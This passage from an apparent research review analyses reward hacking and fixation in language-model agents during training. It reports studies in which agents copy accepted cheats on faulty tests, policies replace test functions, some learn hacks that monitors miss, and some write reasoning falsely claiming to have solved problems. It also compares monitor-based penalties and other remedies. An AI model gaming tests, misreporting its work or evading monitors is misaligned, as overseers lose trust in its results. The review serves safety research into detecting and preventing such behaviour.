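In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents experience of a reward hack through their context. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

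Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. When only the label changed, agents copied the cheat far more often if it was marked as accepted. Adding one line about an audit that had overturned the acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat also cheated.

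Part of the effect comes from permission. When lone agents had no example to copy but were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, cheating rose from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Models also differed greatly. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

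These agents were not fixated, because every honest solution failed the faulty test and left them no better-scoring alternative to miss. Vaid found that even seeing honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The experiments show how much recent experience can increase the frequency of a hack, but they would test for fixation only if honest code could score higher than the cheat.

### Why these effects differ from lock-in during training

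An agent that copies its previous call is using text that it can still see. The small gap between Vaid's fresh agents suggests that clearing the conversation removes this influence. In reinforcement learning, each rollout normally starts without any record of the others, and only changes to the weights persist. A model that is very sensitive to its recent history could therefore still drop a hack quickly once an update favours something else, and a less sensitive model could be slow to drop it.

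Çağatan and Zhao's prompts normally showed only the last two steps, which left the agent little experience to imitate, so the in-context effects can't explain much of the original gridworld result.

The two mechanisms could still reinforce each other. If a developer trains agents that read one another's accepted work, an exploit that a lone agent tries 7% of the time might appear in most rollouts once one agent has succeeded with it. By the gradient equation, it would then start with a large lead over any rare alternative. Testing this would require training with and without the shared record.

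### Prior knowledge can also find the better solution

According to the claim, prior knowledge ends the search early. Stopping early does no harm if the search has already found a good solution, and prior knowledge makes that more likely.

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) used a language model to choose settings for training other models. In each round, the model read the latest results and proposed a change, and the program kept the change only if performance improved. On one text-classification task, three searches averaged 92.4% accuracy with about nine training runs each, while a standard optimiser reached 92.2% with 20. On an image task, 60% of random search's configurations produced nearly useless models, but none of the language model's roughly 25 did.

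The proposals were also narrow. On the image task, two of the three searches worked well and ended with exactly the same 16 settings. The third got stuck, keeping the original optimisation method and finishing at 84.1%, slightly below its starting point of 84.5%. Li also tried accepting some changes that made performance worse, a standard way to help a stuck search, and found no benefit over keeping only improvements. All these tasks use well-known datasets, and the model had probably read a good deal of advice about them, so they are a favourable case for prior knowledge.

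Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested programs that repeatedly show a language model its earlier solutions and ask for a better one. They used harder searches, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. The proposals became more alike as the search continued, and none of the programs reliably recovered from a poor start. Methods that preserved variety gave inconsistent gains, and the quality of the early solutions predicted the final result much better.

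In these searches, an early solution keeps later ones near it, even without weight updates. Whether that helps depends on how good the early solution is. Sakarvadia and colleagues improved established programs by 2% to 21% by first collecting many independent attempts and then continuing from the best. Competence should therefore be most dangerous in the situation that the gridworld claim describes, where the knowledge that leads quickly to a mediocre solution doesn't help find the better one.

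### Designing the decisive experiment

None of these studies combines a known hack, a reachable higher-reward alternative, and starting models that differ only in relevant skill. A modified Boat Race could provide all three with few resources.

Six laps fit into a 50-step episode, so a bonus of 3 points per lap would raise the reward for perfect lap-running from 25 to 43 and leave shuttling at 25. An agent that runs one lap and then shuttles would earn 28, which gives training an easy path towards lap-running. Awarding all 18 bonus points at the end of the sixth lap would remove that path. Researchers could test versions in between to find out how long the bonus must be delayed before policies stay with shuttling.

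Researchers would fine-tune three sets of copies of one pretrained model. The first set would learn to read text boards and walk to a named cell, the skill that Çağatan and Zhao blame. These practice boards would contain no arrow tiles and no rewards. The second set, the control, would see the same boards for the same number of tokens but learn to count symbols on them. The third set would learn to walk to a cell and also to follow closed loops, a skill that helps with laps but not with shuttling. If knowledge protects language models as it protects chess players, the third set should leave the hack soonest.

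Aphale and Liu's results show that fine-tuning can narrow a policy regardless of what it teaches. The examples should therefore include several routes to each target. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers should also check that all sets of copies produce valid moves equally often and have similar entropy over moves.

A second board would remove the hack by giving points for an arrow tile only if the agent had passed the other three since its last visit. Shuttling would then lose points. If the control copies learn to run laps here within the training budget, they are capable of the better strategy. If they don't, their behaviour on the main board doesn't help answer the question, because they may lack the ability.

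The experiment makes two comparisons. In the first, the copies go straight into GRPO. The skilled ones will probably shuttle more at the start, and the comparison measures the total effect of their skill. In the second, all copies first imitate the same mixture of shuttling, laps and failed episodes until each strategy appears equally often and earns about the same in every set. Any remaining difference can't come from a head start. The result would point to one of four conclusions.

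| What happens on the main board | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Skilled copies stay on the hack more often, but not after the frequencies are matched | Skill matters only by giving the hack an early lead |
| Skilled copies stay on it more often even after matching | Skill has a further effect, as a human-like Einstellung effect would predict |
| The sets behave alike in both comparisons | The rewards and the training rule are enough to explain any lock-in |
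| Skilled copies switch to laps sooner | Skill protects against the hack |

The outcome is the share of rollouts that contain laps at each update, up to a training limit fixed in advance. Three runs per set would not be enough, because if three of the six runs got stuck, all three would fall in the same set by chance one time in ten. Detecting a rise in the share of stuck runs from 50% to 80% with the usual 80% power takes about 40 runs per set. That is feasible for a small model on a tiny board but probably not for a large coding agent.

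A coding experiment with fewer, larger runs could check whether the answer carries over. It could use the version of the leap-year task in which a sixth test changes every time. The reward would have to count the tests passed, because an all-or-nothing score would give a fixed list of answers no reward whenever it failed the sixth test. Beforehand, one set of copies would learn how test files work, another would learn calendar arithmetic, and a control set would practise unrelated programming for the same number of tokens.

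## Remedies tested on people, and their counterparts as prompts

Psychologists have tried to stop people from fixating on familiar solutions by warning them, having them take a break, varying their practice, telling them what to avoid and changing how they describe the problem. A developer can put most of these remedies into a prompt. Researchers have tried close equivalents of several of them on language models, mostly without updating the weights.

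### Warnings

Luchins told some of his participants "Don't be blind". According to Futility Closet, more than half of them then found the short solution, whereas over 80% of people in his standard experiment missed it. Other attempts seem to have gone less well. A follow-up paper calls the efforts to prevent or weaken the effect on the whole "quite ineffective", according to its opening as reproduced by the experiment-software company Psychology Software Tools.

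A small experiment, *Einstellung*, tested whether knowing about the effect helps. Twenty-four people solved a series of problems with one method and then met an easy problem that the method couldn't solve. Eight worked without interruption, an unexpected event interrupted another eight, and the rest read a message explaining that solving harder problems can blind a person to an easy one. The interrupted group was a useful control because a pause alone might have helped. The explanation helped, but with eight people per group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

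MacGregor, Cunningham and Walinga (2020), in *An Experimental Comparison of Approaches to Training Insight*, reviewed 30 experiments that trained people to solve problems requiring a sudden change of view. Teaching people to question their assumptions or reformulate the problem had a significant benefit in 19 of 21 tests. Some of the benefits were small, and the review covered only peer-reviewed journals, which tend to publish positive results. In the earliest experiment, from 1933, Norman Maier told people to keep an open mind and avoid staying in a rut. They solved 49% of the problems, compared with 40% for people who hadn't heard the advice, but Maier reported no significance test. In the first of two new experiments by MacGregor and colleagues, spoken instructions worked but written ones didn't. In the second, written instructions worked too.

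For a language model, the counterpart of these remedies is a line in the prompt. Vaid's agents copied a cheat less often when they read in the prompt that an audit had overturned the cheat's acceptance. Çağatan and Zhao used an exploration prompt during training, which delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

### Breaks

Setting a problem aside for a while, which psychologists call incubation, also helps somewhat. Sio and Ormerod's 2009 meta-analysis, *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, found a modest average benefit, which was larger on tasks that require many ideas than on puzzles with one solution. Some individual studies found no benefit.

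One explanation is that the misleading idea fades from memory during the break. Text in a model's context doesn't fade, so the equivalent of a break is a new conversation. In Vaid's experiments, starting one removed most of the influence of an accepted cheat.

However, a model in a new conversation still has the same policy and often produces the same idea. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted every idea by type of exercise, psychological need and product form. The first ideas from ten randomly sampled people covered 9.0 different combinations on average, compared with 6.0 for ten model sessions. A newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, was even more repetitive.

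Giving each GPT-4o session a different, randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised the figure to 9.5. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised it less. But the random personas made the later ideas within each session more alike.

Training rollouts normally start afresh already, so a break would add nothing. Personas could make the starts more varied. But GRPO compares rollouts within a group that shares a prompt, so if each group had its own persona, the algorithm would never directly compare strategies from different personas. A developer would have to vary the persona within a group and check that the personas changed the agent's actions as well as its wording.

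### Varied practice

Crooks and McNeil made people less flexible by having them practise one method 40 times, so the natural remedy is to practise several, but there is little direct evidence for this. Erik Dane, who studies expertise in organisations, proposed in 2010 that experts would stay flexible if their field kept changing or if they spent more time on tasks outside it. Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, found that nobody had tested either idea.

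Laboratory studies have tested a related remedy, practice in producing alternatives. MacGregor and colleagues count a significant benefit in four of seven tests. All three failures come from one 1961 study, in which people listed many uses, or unusual uses, for objects and then had to tie together two hanging cords too far apart to reach at once. The practice didn't help them find the solution, which is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it.

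For a language model, varied practice would mean fine-tuning on several kinds of solution to each problem before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning studies by Bansal and by Aphale and Liu suggest that narrow practice does harm, since heavy imitation of a single set of solutions left policies with less room to improve. They don't show that variety would prevent lock-in. The small models in *Echo Chamber* had practised several solution formats during pretraining, but still ended up using only one after reinforcement learning.

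### Telling people what to avoid

In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith showed that engineers who saw an example design tended to copy its features, including its faults. In 2005, Chrysikou and Weisberg adapted the test for people without design training. One task was to design a cheap, disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. One group saw only the task, a second also saw a flawed design and a description of its problems, and a third saw all of this and was told which elements to avoid. Seeing the flawed design led people to reuse its elements even though they knew about the problems, but telling them which elements to avoid reduced this.

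The remedy is unreliable. Deng and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Galinsky and colleagues in which people borrowed from examples without realising it, even after being told not to. Language models can behave similarly. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the shared record, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there also cheated.

Deng and colleagues also gave people and models a similar procedure for moving away from their own first ideas. Both listed ten short ideas and revised them to be more different, and the models then expanded each one into a full description. The researchers counted how many new categories each further idea added, up to three.

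| Who produced the ideas | One idea after another | List, then revise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.88 | 1.07 |

People and GPT-4o narrowed at the same rate without the procedure, but only GPT-4o improved with it. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because models are trained to follow instructions, whereas a person who tries not to think of something often keeps thinking of it.

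But the instructions differed slightly. The model had to make its ideas bolder and more distinct from one another, while people had to make each idea as different as possible from its own first version. A person could do that perfectly and still end up with ten similar ideas. The evidence of a benefit for models is stronger than the evidence of no benefit for people, because two newer models produced the same ranking of conditions.

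### Describing objects by their parts

People often fail to see that an object can serve an unfamiliar purpose, which psychologists call functional fixedness. Tony McCaffrey's *Innovation Relies on the Obscure* (2012) tested a remedy, the generic-parts technique. The solver divides an object into parts and asks whether each part can be divided further and whether its description implies a use. If the description implies a use, the solver describes the part by its shape and material instead.

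MindBlog's post of the same name (2012) gives an example. The task is to fasten two heavy steel rings together with a long candle, a match and a steel cube. Melted wax is too weak. The candle's wick is a string that can tie the rings together, but the word "wick" suggests burning. Once people notice the string, they easily free it, for instance by scraping the wax off against the edge of the cube.

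People trained in the technique solved 67% more problems than a control group. Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?* adds that the trained group solved more than 80% of the problems, which implies that the control group solved about half.

The technique does not seem to help people produce more ideas. In *Effectiveness of generic-parts technique in idea generation*, 94 undergraduates suggested unusual uses for an umbrella, and those who had learned the technique came up with fewer than the control group. The control group had just written down the first word that came to mind for each of 180 words, which may have been good practice for the test. Munoz Rubke and colleagues (2018) found that functional fixedness blocked people in simple puzzles but played no role in harder ones, so removing it may do little for hard problems.

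A developer could ask a model to describe every tool and file by its parts before planning. This might increase hacking in a coding environment, because the model would describe a test file as text it can edit rather than by its use, as the standard that the code has to meet.

### Prompts for unusual ideas

Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared many such prompts in *IDEAFix*. They wrote 81 short design tasks, such as designing an irrigation system or writing messages for a political campaign, and made further versions by adding adjectives. Five language models answered them under 25 prompts. Two of the prompts were plain requests used as controls, 19 followed established creativity methods, and four were short prompts written specifically for language models.

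Software converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured distances between ideas. Diversity is an idea's distance from the nearest other idea in the same list. Novelty is its distance from the nearest idea that the control prompts produced, and rarity is the same measure with the ideas from all 25 prompts as the reference. These are the averages for five of the prompts:

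| Prompt | Ideas per list | Diversity | Novelty | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.2 | 0.433 | 0.468 | 0.237 |
| Best of the short prompts | 23.6 | 0.460 | 0.525 | 0.294 |
| Brainstorming that asks for wild ideas | 30.3 | 0.438 | 0.498 | 0.268 |
| Best version of TRIZ, an engineering method | 9.3 | 0.465 | 0.542 | 0.289 |
| Weakest version of design thinking | 13.9 | 0.448 | 0.464 | 0.226 |

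Shorter lists tend to score higher on diversity because each idea has fewer neighbours. The fairest comparison is therefore between the control and the best short prompt, whose lists were almost equally long. The short prompt scored 6% higher on diversity, 12% higher on novelty and 24% higher on rarity. The novelty figure overstates its advantage, because novelty is defined as distance from the control prompts' own ideas.

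Carichon and colleagues write that every method-based prompt beat the controls, but in their full results the weakest design-thinking prompt scored below both controls on novelty and rarity. Elaborate methods generally added little to a plain request to go outside conventional categories or to include wild ideas. Adding surprising or negative adjectives to the task also raised novelty. Whatever the prompt, the five models' ideas remained similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

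The models' ideas were less novel and less diverse on 11 classic creativity tasks, which were probably in their training data, than on the full set of tasks. Carichon and colleagues see this as a pull towards familiar answers. However, most tasks in the full set had added adjectives and the classic tasks had none, which may account for the difference.

*IDEAFix* measures the variety of ideas but not their quality, so it can't show whether a model missed an idea that would have served the model's own goal better.

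### Agents that change tools but keep the principle

Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues found that working with real jars made people less rigid, perhaps because handling the jars suggests new moves. An agent in an interactive environment also sees the result of each action. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents can change approach when their usual one stops working.

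Their benchmark, MUTATE, has ten text-based scenarios similar to escape rooms. Each stage has four solutions that rely on different principles. To deal with a beehive, for instance, an agent can wear protection and remove it, calm the bees with smoke, call experts whose number is on a flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree. Agents get four attempts at each scenario and can't reuse a solution that has worked.

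Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, found 30 of the 56 solutions (54%), while people found 80% on average. When one approach failed, the models usually tried another tool that relied on the same principle. For a rusty gate, Claude considered detergent, a metal pipe, a coin and other objects, but nearly all its ideas were ways to lubricate the gate or lever it open. Models also built the right tool but used it on the most visible target instead of at the intermediate step where it was needed.

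Park and colleagues' remedy, ReDNA, records failed actions, grouped by the object the agent was trying to affect. When failures on one object pass a threshold, ReDNA asks the model for two to four ideas, using a prompt that describes only the scene, the tools and the possible actions. The prompt leaves out the goal and the past failures so that the model can't reject an idea before proposing it. A further prompt restores that information and asks the model to choose among its ideas. Park and colleagues compared ReDNA with Self-Refine, which has the model check its own plans, and EscapeAgent, an earlier method for escape-room tasks.

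| Share of solutions found | No remedy | Self-Refine | EscapeAgent | ReDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 45% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 52% | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 48% | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23% | 23% | 41% | 52% |

In one scenario, an infected crowd blocks a door, and a foul-smelling rag fails to disguise the agent. With ReDNA, Claude kept the idea of a smell disguise but reasoned that the smell had covered too little of its body. It combined the rag with a lab gown and got through.

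The record of failures alone raised GPT-5.4's solutions from 27 to 33 out of 56, about half of ReDNA's total benefit. Hiding the goal while the model generated ideas added five more. That difference is small, and all ten scenarios come from the same researchers, so the value of hiding the goal needs further testing.

MUTATE is closer to the human experiments than *IDEAFix* is, because a model that repeats a blocked solution fails the task. ReDNA's gains show that the models could find many of the solutions they had missed. But the benchmark doesn't show that earlier success caused the misses, since the remaining solutions may have been harder to find. Giving fresh agents the same scenarios with the familiar solution already blocked would distinguish the two explanations, as the changed board did in chess.

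### A prompt during training

A person who is told "Don't be blind" usually wants the better solution and will keep using it once they see it. In training, a warning in the prompt only changes what the policy samples. The updates then reinforce whatever gets more reward under that prompt, even if that means ignoring the warning.

If the better solution earns more observed reward, even a weak warning could help a great deal. In the earlier worked example, the hack began at 30% of attempts and the better solution at 2%, and the better solution caught up after about 2,700 updates. If a warning changed those starting shares to 28% and 4%, the same equation gives about 650 updates. With starting shares of 22% and 10%, it gives about 110.

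If the hack earns more than honest work, the same arithmetic shows that a warning may only delay it. Suppose the rewards in the example are swapped, so that the hack earns 1.0 and honest work 0.6, and a strong warning cuts the hack to 2% of attempts while honest work starts at 30%. The policy then works honestly for most of 2,700 updates before the hack overtakes honest work. A developer who stopped the run earlier would conclude that the warning had worked. The delay was much shorter in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, where hacking soon returned despite a prompt that forbade it.

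A developer can estimate which case applies by sampling the untrained model with and without the warning, and recording how often each strategy appears and how much reward it receives. After training, the developer also needs to test the policy without the warning, since users won't include it in their prompts.

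## Remedies applied during training

A prompt changes only what a policy samples, but during training a developer can also change the reward, the data and the update rule. Which to change first depends on how much observed reward the missed solution would earn compared with the hack.

| Average reward of the missed solution | What wider exploration does | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the hack's | Finds the solution, which training then reinforces | How the policy explores |
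| The same | Finds the solution but gives no reason to keep it | The starting policy, or a detail of the reward that breaks the tie |
| Lower | Finds the hack sooner | The reward |

These are averages, so if the hack always earns full marks and honest code earns them a third of the time, the honest code belongs in the bottom row.

### If the better solution pays more, widen exploration

**Entropy bonuses.** Çağatan and Zhao found that an entropy bonus either changed nothing or ruined the text. The bonus does not distinguish unlikely tokens that start a new idea from those that are just noise. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) tries to separate the two. Meaningful unlikely tokens tend to be somewhat more probable than noise, so the method filters out the least probable tokens and keeps training from eliminating the other unlikely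 ones. Training continued for about 3,000 updates, and accuracy ended 2.66 points above the baselines. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) intervenes during generation, making a chosen steering token more likely at sentence boundaries where the policy is uncertain. This can change the direction of the rest of the answer. The method could suit policies like the one Zhou and Li studied, which could still finish solutions that it no longer started.

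**Asymmetric clipping.** Under the usual clipping rule, training stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times what it was when the rollouts were generated. A token at 1% therefore needs about 22 batches of rollouts to reach 50%, even if every update raises its probability. DAPO increases the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8, which cuts the minimum to about 16 batches. The change has no effect in runs that make one update per batch, because the policy being updated is still the one that generated the rollouts.

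DAPO is one of the few exploration methods that researchers have tested on a task with a hack. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer or refuse questions about images, with a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With GRPO, between 48% and 53% of outputs were hacks, depending on model size. With DAPO, 67% were hacks at 2 billion parameters, 49% at 4 billion and 46% at 8 billion. DAPO changes more than the clipping limit, so the difference may have another cause. No honest answer could earn more than the refusal phrase, so the experiment shows how exploration affects the spread of a hack but not whether it helps a policy leave one.

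**Training on pass@k.** Here the algorithm rewards a set of rollouts for its best member. The effect is easy to calculate for the earlier example, in which the hack earns 0.6 and starts at 30%, the better solution earns 1.0 and starts at 2%, and the rest fail. If $b$ is the probability of the better solution and $f$ the probability of failure, the average best reward among four rollouts is

$$1 - 0.4(1-b)^4 - 0.6f^4$$

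Training can maximise the best reward in a set of four attempts instead of the average reward. At the start, this pushes the hack up 3.6 times as strongly as the better solution, compared with 7.5 times under ordinary training. Once the hack has reached 97%, ordinary training still pushes it up slightly, but best-of-four training pushes it down because another copy of the hack adds almost nothing to a set that already contains one.

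The method therefore addresses fixation directly, but it can't favour the honest solution when a pass/fail test also accepts the hack, because a set containing either one earns full reward. If the hack is the rare strategy with the higher reward, the method also speeds up learning of the hack.

**Bonuses for rare outcomes.** Instead of rewarding uncertain wording, some methods reward unusual results.

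- *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a bonus that depends on how rarely the policy has reached a final answer.
- *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) rewards unusual solution ideas. Entropy stayed steady or rose in three model families, while it fell under GRPO.
- *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a bonus based on the model's internal activations. It averages the activations over each rollout and gives more to rollouts whose averages point in a direction that few others in the group share.

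More variety does not always improve results. According to *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), adding a novelty bonus to DAPO made answers more diverse but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. The paper instead trains separate explorer models, filters their output for correctness and quality, and trains the main model on what remains. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus based on actions, given when an agent retrieved a set of documents that no other rollout in the batch had retrieved. The agent gained four problems and lost three, which was worse than training on the task reward alone.

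A policy can also hack the diversity bonus. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) therefore gives the bonus only for correct answers and reduces it over time. This protects against varied nonsense, but varied hacks still receive the bonus if the checker accepts them as correct.

**Larger groups.** *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a rare strategy gets fewer updates when groups are small. The gridworld study used groups of only four. Larger groups are more likely to include rare solutions, but also rare hacks. In the *SimHack* runs, raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 could make hacking start sooner. This also raised the total number of rollouts per update from 256 to 1,024, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of batch size. If a hack starts at 0.09% of attempts, the larger batch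 raises the chance that at least one appears in an update from 21% to 60%.

**Resets of the reference model.** In a reset, the developer replaces the reference copy in GRPO's drift penalty with the current policy, as the ProRL project did during its long runs. This lets the policy keep moving, but the timing matters. When a penalty with weight $\beta$ is added to the average reward, the best policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to

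$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r_a/\beta}$$

In the worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy uses the better solution 78% of the time if the reference is the original model. Resetting the reference when the hack has reached 97% lowers this to 38%, because the penalty then holds the policy near the hack. With the much smaller penalty weights common in practice, a reset would hardly change the final policy, although it could still slow the escape from the hack. A developer should check which strategies the policy is using before resetting the reference.

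Researchers have evaluated most of these methods on mathematics and similar tasks, where a policy can narrow without hacking. Entropy bonuses, DAPO and extra rollouts have been tested on tasks that include a hack, but mostly ones where honest work earned no more than the hack. Those tests provide little evidence about tasks where honest work earns more, which is where exploration should help.

A medical chat environment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) could provide a better test. A patient suggests a diagnosis, which is right half the time. The model earns 1 point for matching the physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. A model that always agrees averages 0.75, so one that ignores the suggestion has to be right in roughly three quarters of cases to do better. Wong and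 colleagues describe agreement as a suboptimal strategy that models learn anyway, but whether these models were fixated depends on whether they could reach that accuracy, or at least recognise the clearly wrong suggestions. Wong and colleagues tested monitors in this environment but not exploration methods.

### If both pay the same, break the tie or change the start

When two strategies earn the same reward, the one that is more common early in training tends to stay more common, so the simplest remedy is to give the intended strategy slightly more reward. The lap bonus proposed for Boat Race does this. In a coding task, the developer can add tests that the hack fails.

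To be useful, a tie-breaking bonus has to be large compared with the ordinary variation in reward within each strategy. Because GRPO rescales small differences, even a tiny bonus would work if every rollout carried out its strategy perfectly, but real rollouts waste moves. The trained Boat Race agents fell about 3 points short of the maximum, so a bonus of 0.1 would be lost among the differences caused by those wasted moves.

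If the developer can't tell the two strategies apart when scoring them, the remaining option is to make the model favor the intended one before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, describes a version of this. Its developers noticed a tendency to hack in early experiments, made training examples from those cases, and included them in a stage before reinforcement learning. They also changed the environments, so the report doesn't isolate the examples' effect.

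Changing how often the model uses each strategy at the start of training is less reliable than changing the reward. It helps only while the hack and honest attempts earn the same reward on average. If the hack works more often, it will eventually overtake honest attempts even if it starts out less common.

### If the hack pays more, correct the reward

The best-documented example is the benchmark of programming problems in *Steering RL Training*. Its loophole and rewards are nearly the same as in Wu and Tang's experiment. The model gets 0.5 points for correctly formatted code and 3 more for passing tests that it can replace. Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training, and hacked in 79% after 200 updates with no remedy. It could solve only a minority of the problems, so hacking again earned far more on average than trying to solve them.

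The benchmark compared two ways of using a monitor that flags hacks: a penalty, which subtracts points from flagged rollouts, and screening, which removes them from the policy update. The researchers ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of which rollouts were hacks | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations | 0% hacking | Hacking took over in one run of three |
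| Language model acting as judge | No run above 20% hacking | Hacking took over in two runs of three |

Penalties worked better than screening because they discourage hacking, whereas screening only stops training from rewarding it. Hacking still increased slowly under perfect screening because the model continued to write correct solutions that also replaced the test function. These weren't full hacks, so they stayed in the training data and reinforced the habit. Screening can also fail when it removes too much. In one run, it discarded more than half of the rollouts, so the few hacks it missed dominated the update.

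However, screening harmed the model's coding less than penalties did. At the same monitor accuracy, performance was 2.3 points higher with screening than with penalties, which also apply to legitimate code that the monitor flags by mistake.

**How large a penalty has to be.** One run failed although its monitor was 90% accurate. The penalty was 3 points, so a caught hack earned 0.5 and a missed one 3.5. The average was

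$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

A hack still earns 0.8 points on average, more than the 0.5 points for an honest failure. GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem, so hacking still has an advantage on any problem the model can't solve. If the monitor catches a fraction $d$ of hacks, the penalty must exceed $3/d$ points to remove that advantage, which is about 3.3 points at 90% detection and 6 points at 50%. An average over the whole batch would hide the problem, because easier tasks raise it above 0.8.

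Wong and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten seeds and runs of 400 updates, and got less encouraging results. Most runs still learned to hack under a basic penalty from either a probe or a judge. Their basic probe had been trained on other kinds of data, whereas the probe in the earlier benchmark had seen hacks from the same environment, which may explain the difference. Policies can also learn to write hacks that a particular monitor misses. Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop hacking at all, but 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers under a very strong penalty, which rose with the monitor's score and had double the usual weight.

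Other signals can trigger the penalty. Wu and Tang used a model's internal "shortcut" direction and reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B from 79% to 18%.

A developer can also narrow the gap between the rewards for hacking and honest work by raising the reward for honest work. Wong and colleagues replaced some hard problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. By the benchmark's scoring, that raises the average honest reward from 1.1 to about 2.0, still well below the hack's 3.5. Without a monitor, 60% of runs learned to hack, compared with all of them on the hard set, and hacking began about 70 updates later. Extending the runs from 400 to 800 updates made little difference.

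In the *SimHack* experiments, ordering the problems from easy to hard brought on hacking sooner than many other orders of the same problems, probably because the hard problems came last, when few correct answers competed with the hack. Four orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. The loophole remained open, so the delay is useful mainly to developers who plan to stop training before hacking takes over.

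Developers can decide which loopholes to close first by estimating how often each would be rewarded. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* scores each loophole before training by multiplying how often the policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying this score by 256 gives the expected number of rewarded hacks in an update with 256 rollouts. A loophole that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 5% of the time gives 0.26 per update. One that appears in 0.1% of answers but is accepted 80% of the time gives 0.20, so it is almost as urgent. About 4,000 samples, or 5% of the rollouts in a training run, were enough to find every loophole that could win in those experiments.

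The *MiMo-V2.6* developers looked for loopholes in their training environments, where coding agents could pass tests by finding a published fix online or recovering one from files left behind when the environment was built. They cleaned the environments, screened them adversarially for exploits and audited rollouts during training. The screening found many exploits that the cleaning had missed and that had not appeared in training. Correcting a reward therefore takes repeated searches, and some loopholes will probably remain.

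### Constrain the update when the reward can't be fixed

A developer who doesn't know what the hack will be can't penalise it directly, but can restrict how the policy changes. This is usually done with a KL penalty, which penalises drift from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is largest when the policy adopts behaviour that the reference model rarely produced. This discourages a hack that was rare at the start, but it discourages a rare better solution just as much.

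Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack, and then wrote reasoning that falsely described solving the problem. A strong enough penalty can stop hacking but may also stop useful learning.

**Persona-based regularisation.** In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that trade-off by applying the penalty under a different prompt. They start from the idea that a model's default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions, also influences its behaviour under other prompts. In 120 fine-tuned models, habits spread more widely to other prompts when they were learned under a prompt that produced activations close to the default persona's.

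Their method trains the policy under a single system prompt that casts it as a programmer. At the same time, it samples answers without a system prompt and penalises the policy for departing from the original model on those answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on the test-replacement loophole.

| Training method | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, no system prompt | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt |
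|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 38.0% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 41.8% | 45.4% | 43.3% |
| GRPO with a stronger ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 0% | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| GRPO with persona-based regularisation | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% | 45.1% |

Hacking fell sharply under all four prompts that Zhao and colleagues tried. The benefit for accuracy is less certain. The persona-based method scored 3 to 5 points above the ordinary penalty under every prompt, but individual runs varied by similar amounts, and plain GRPO gained nothing when tested without a system prompt.

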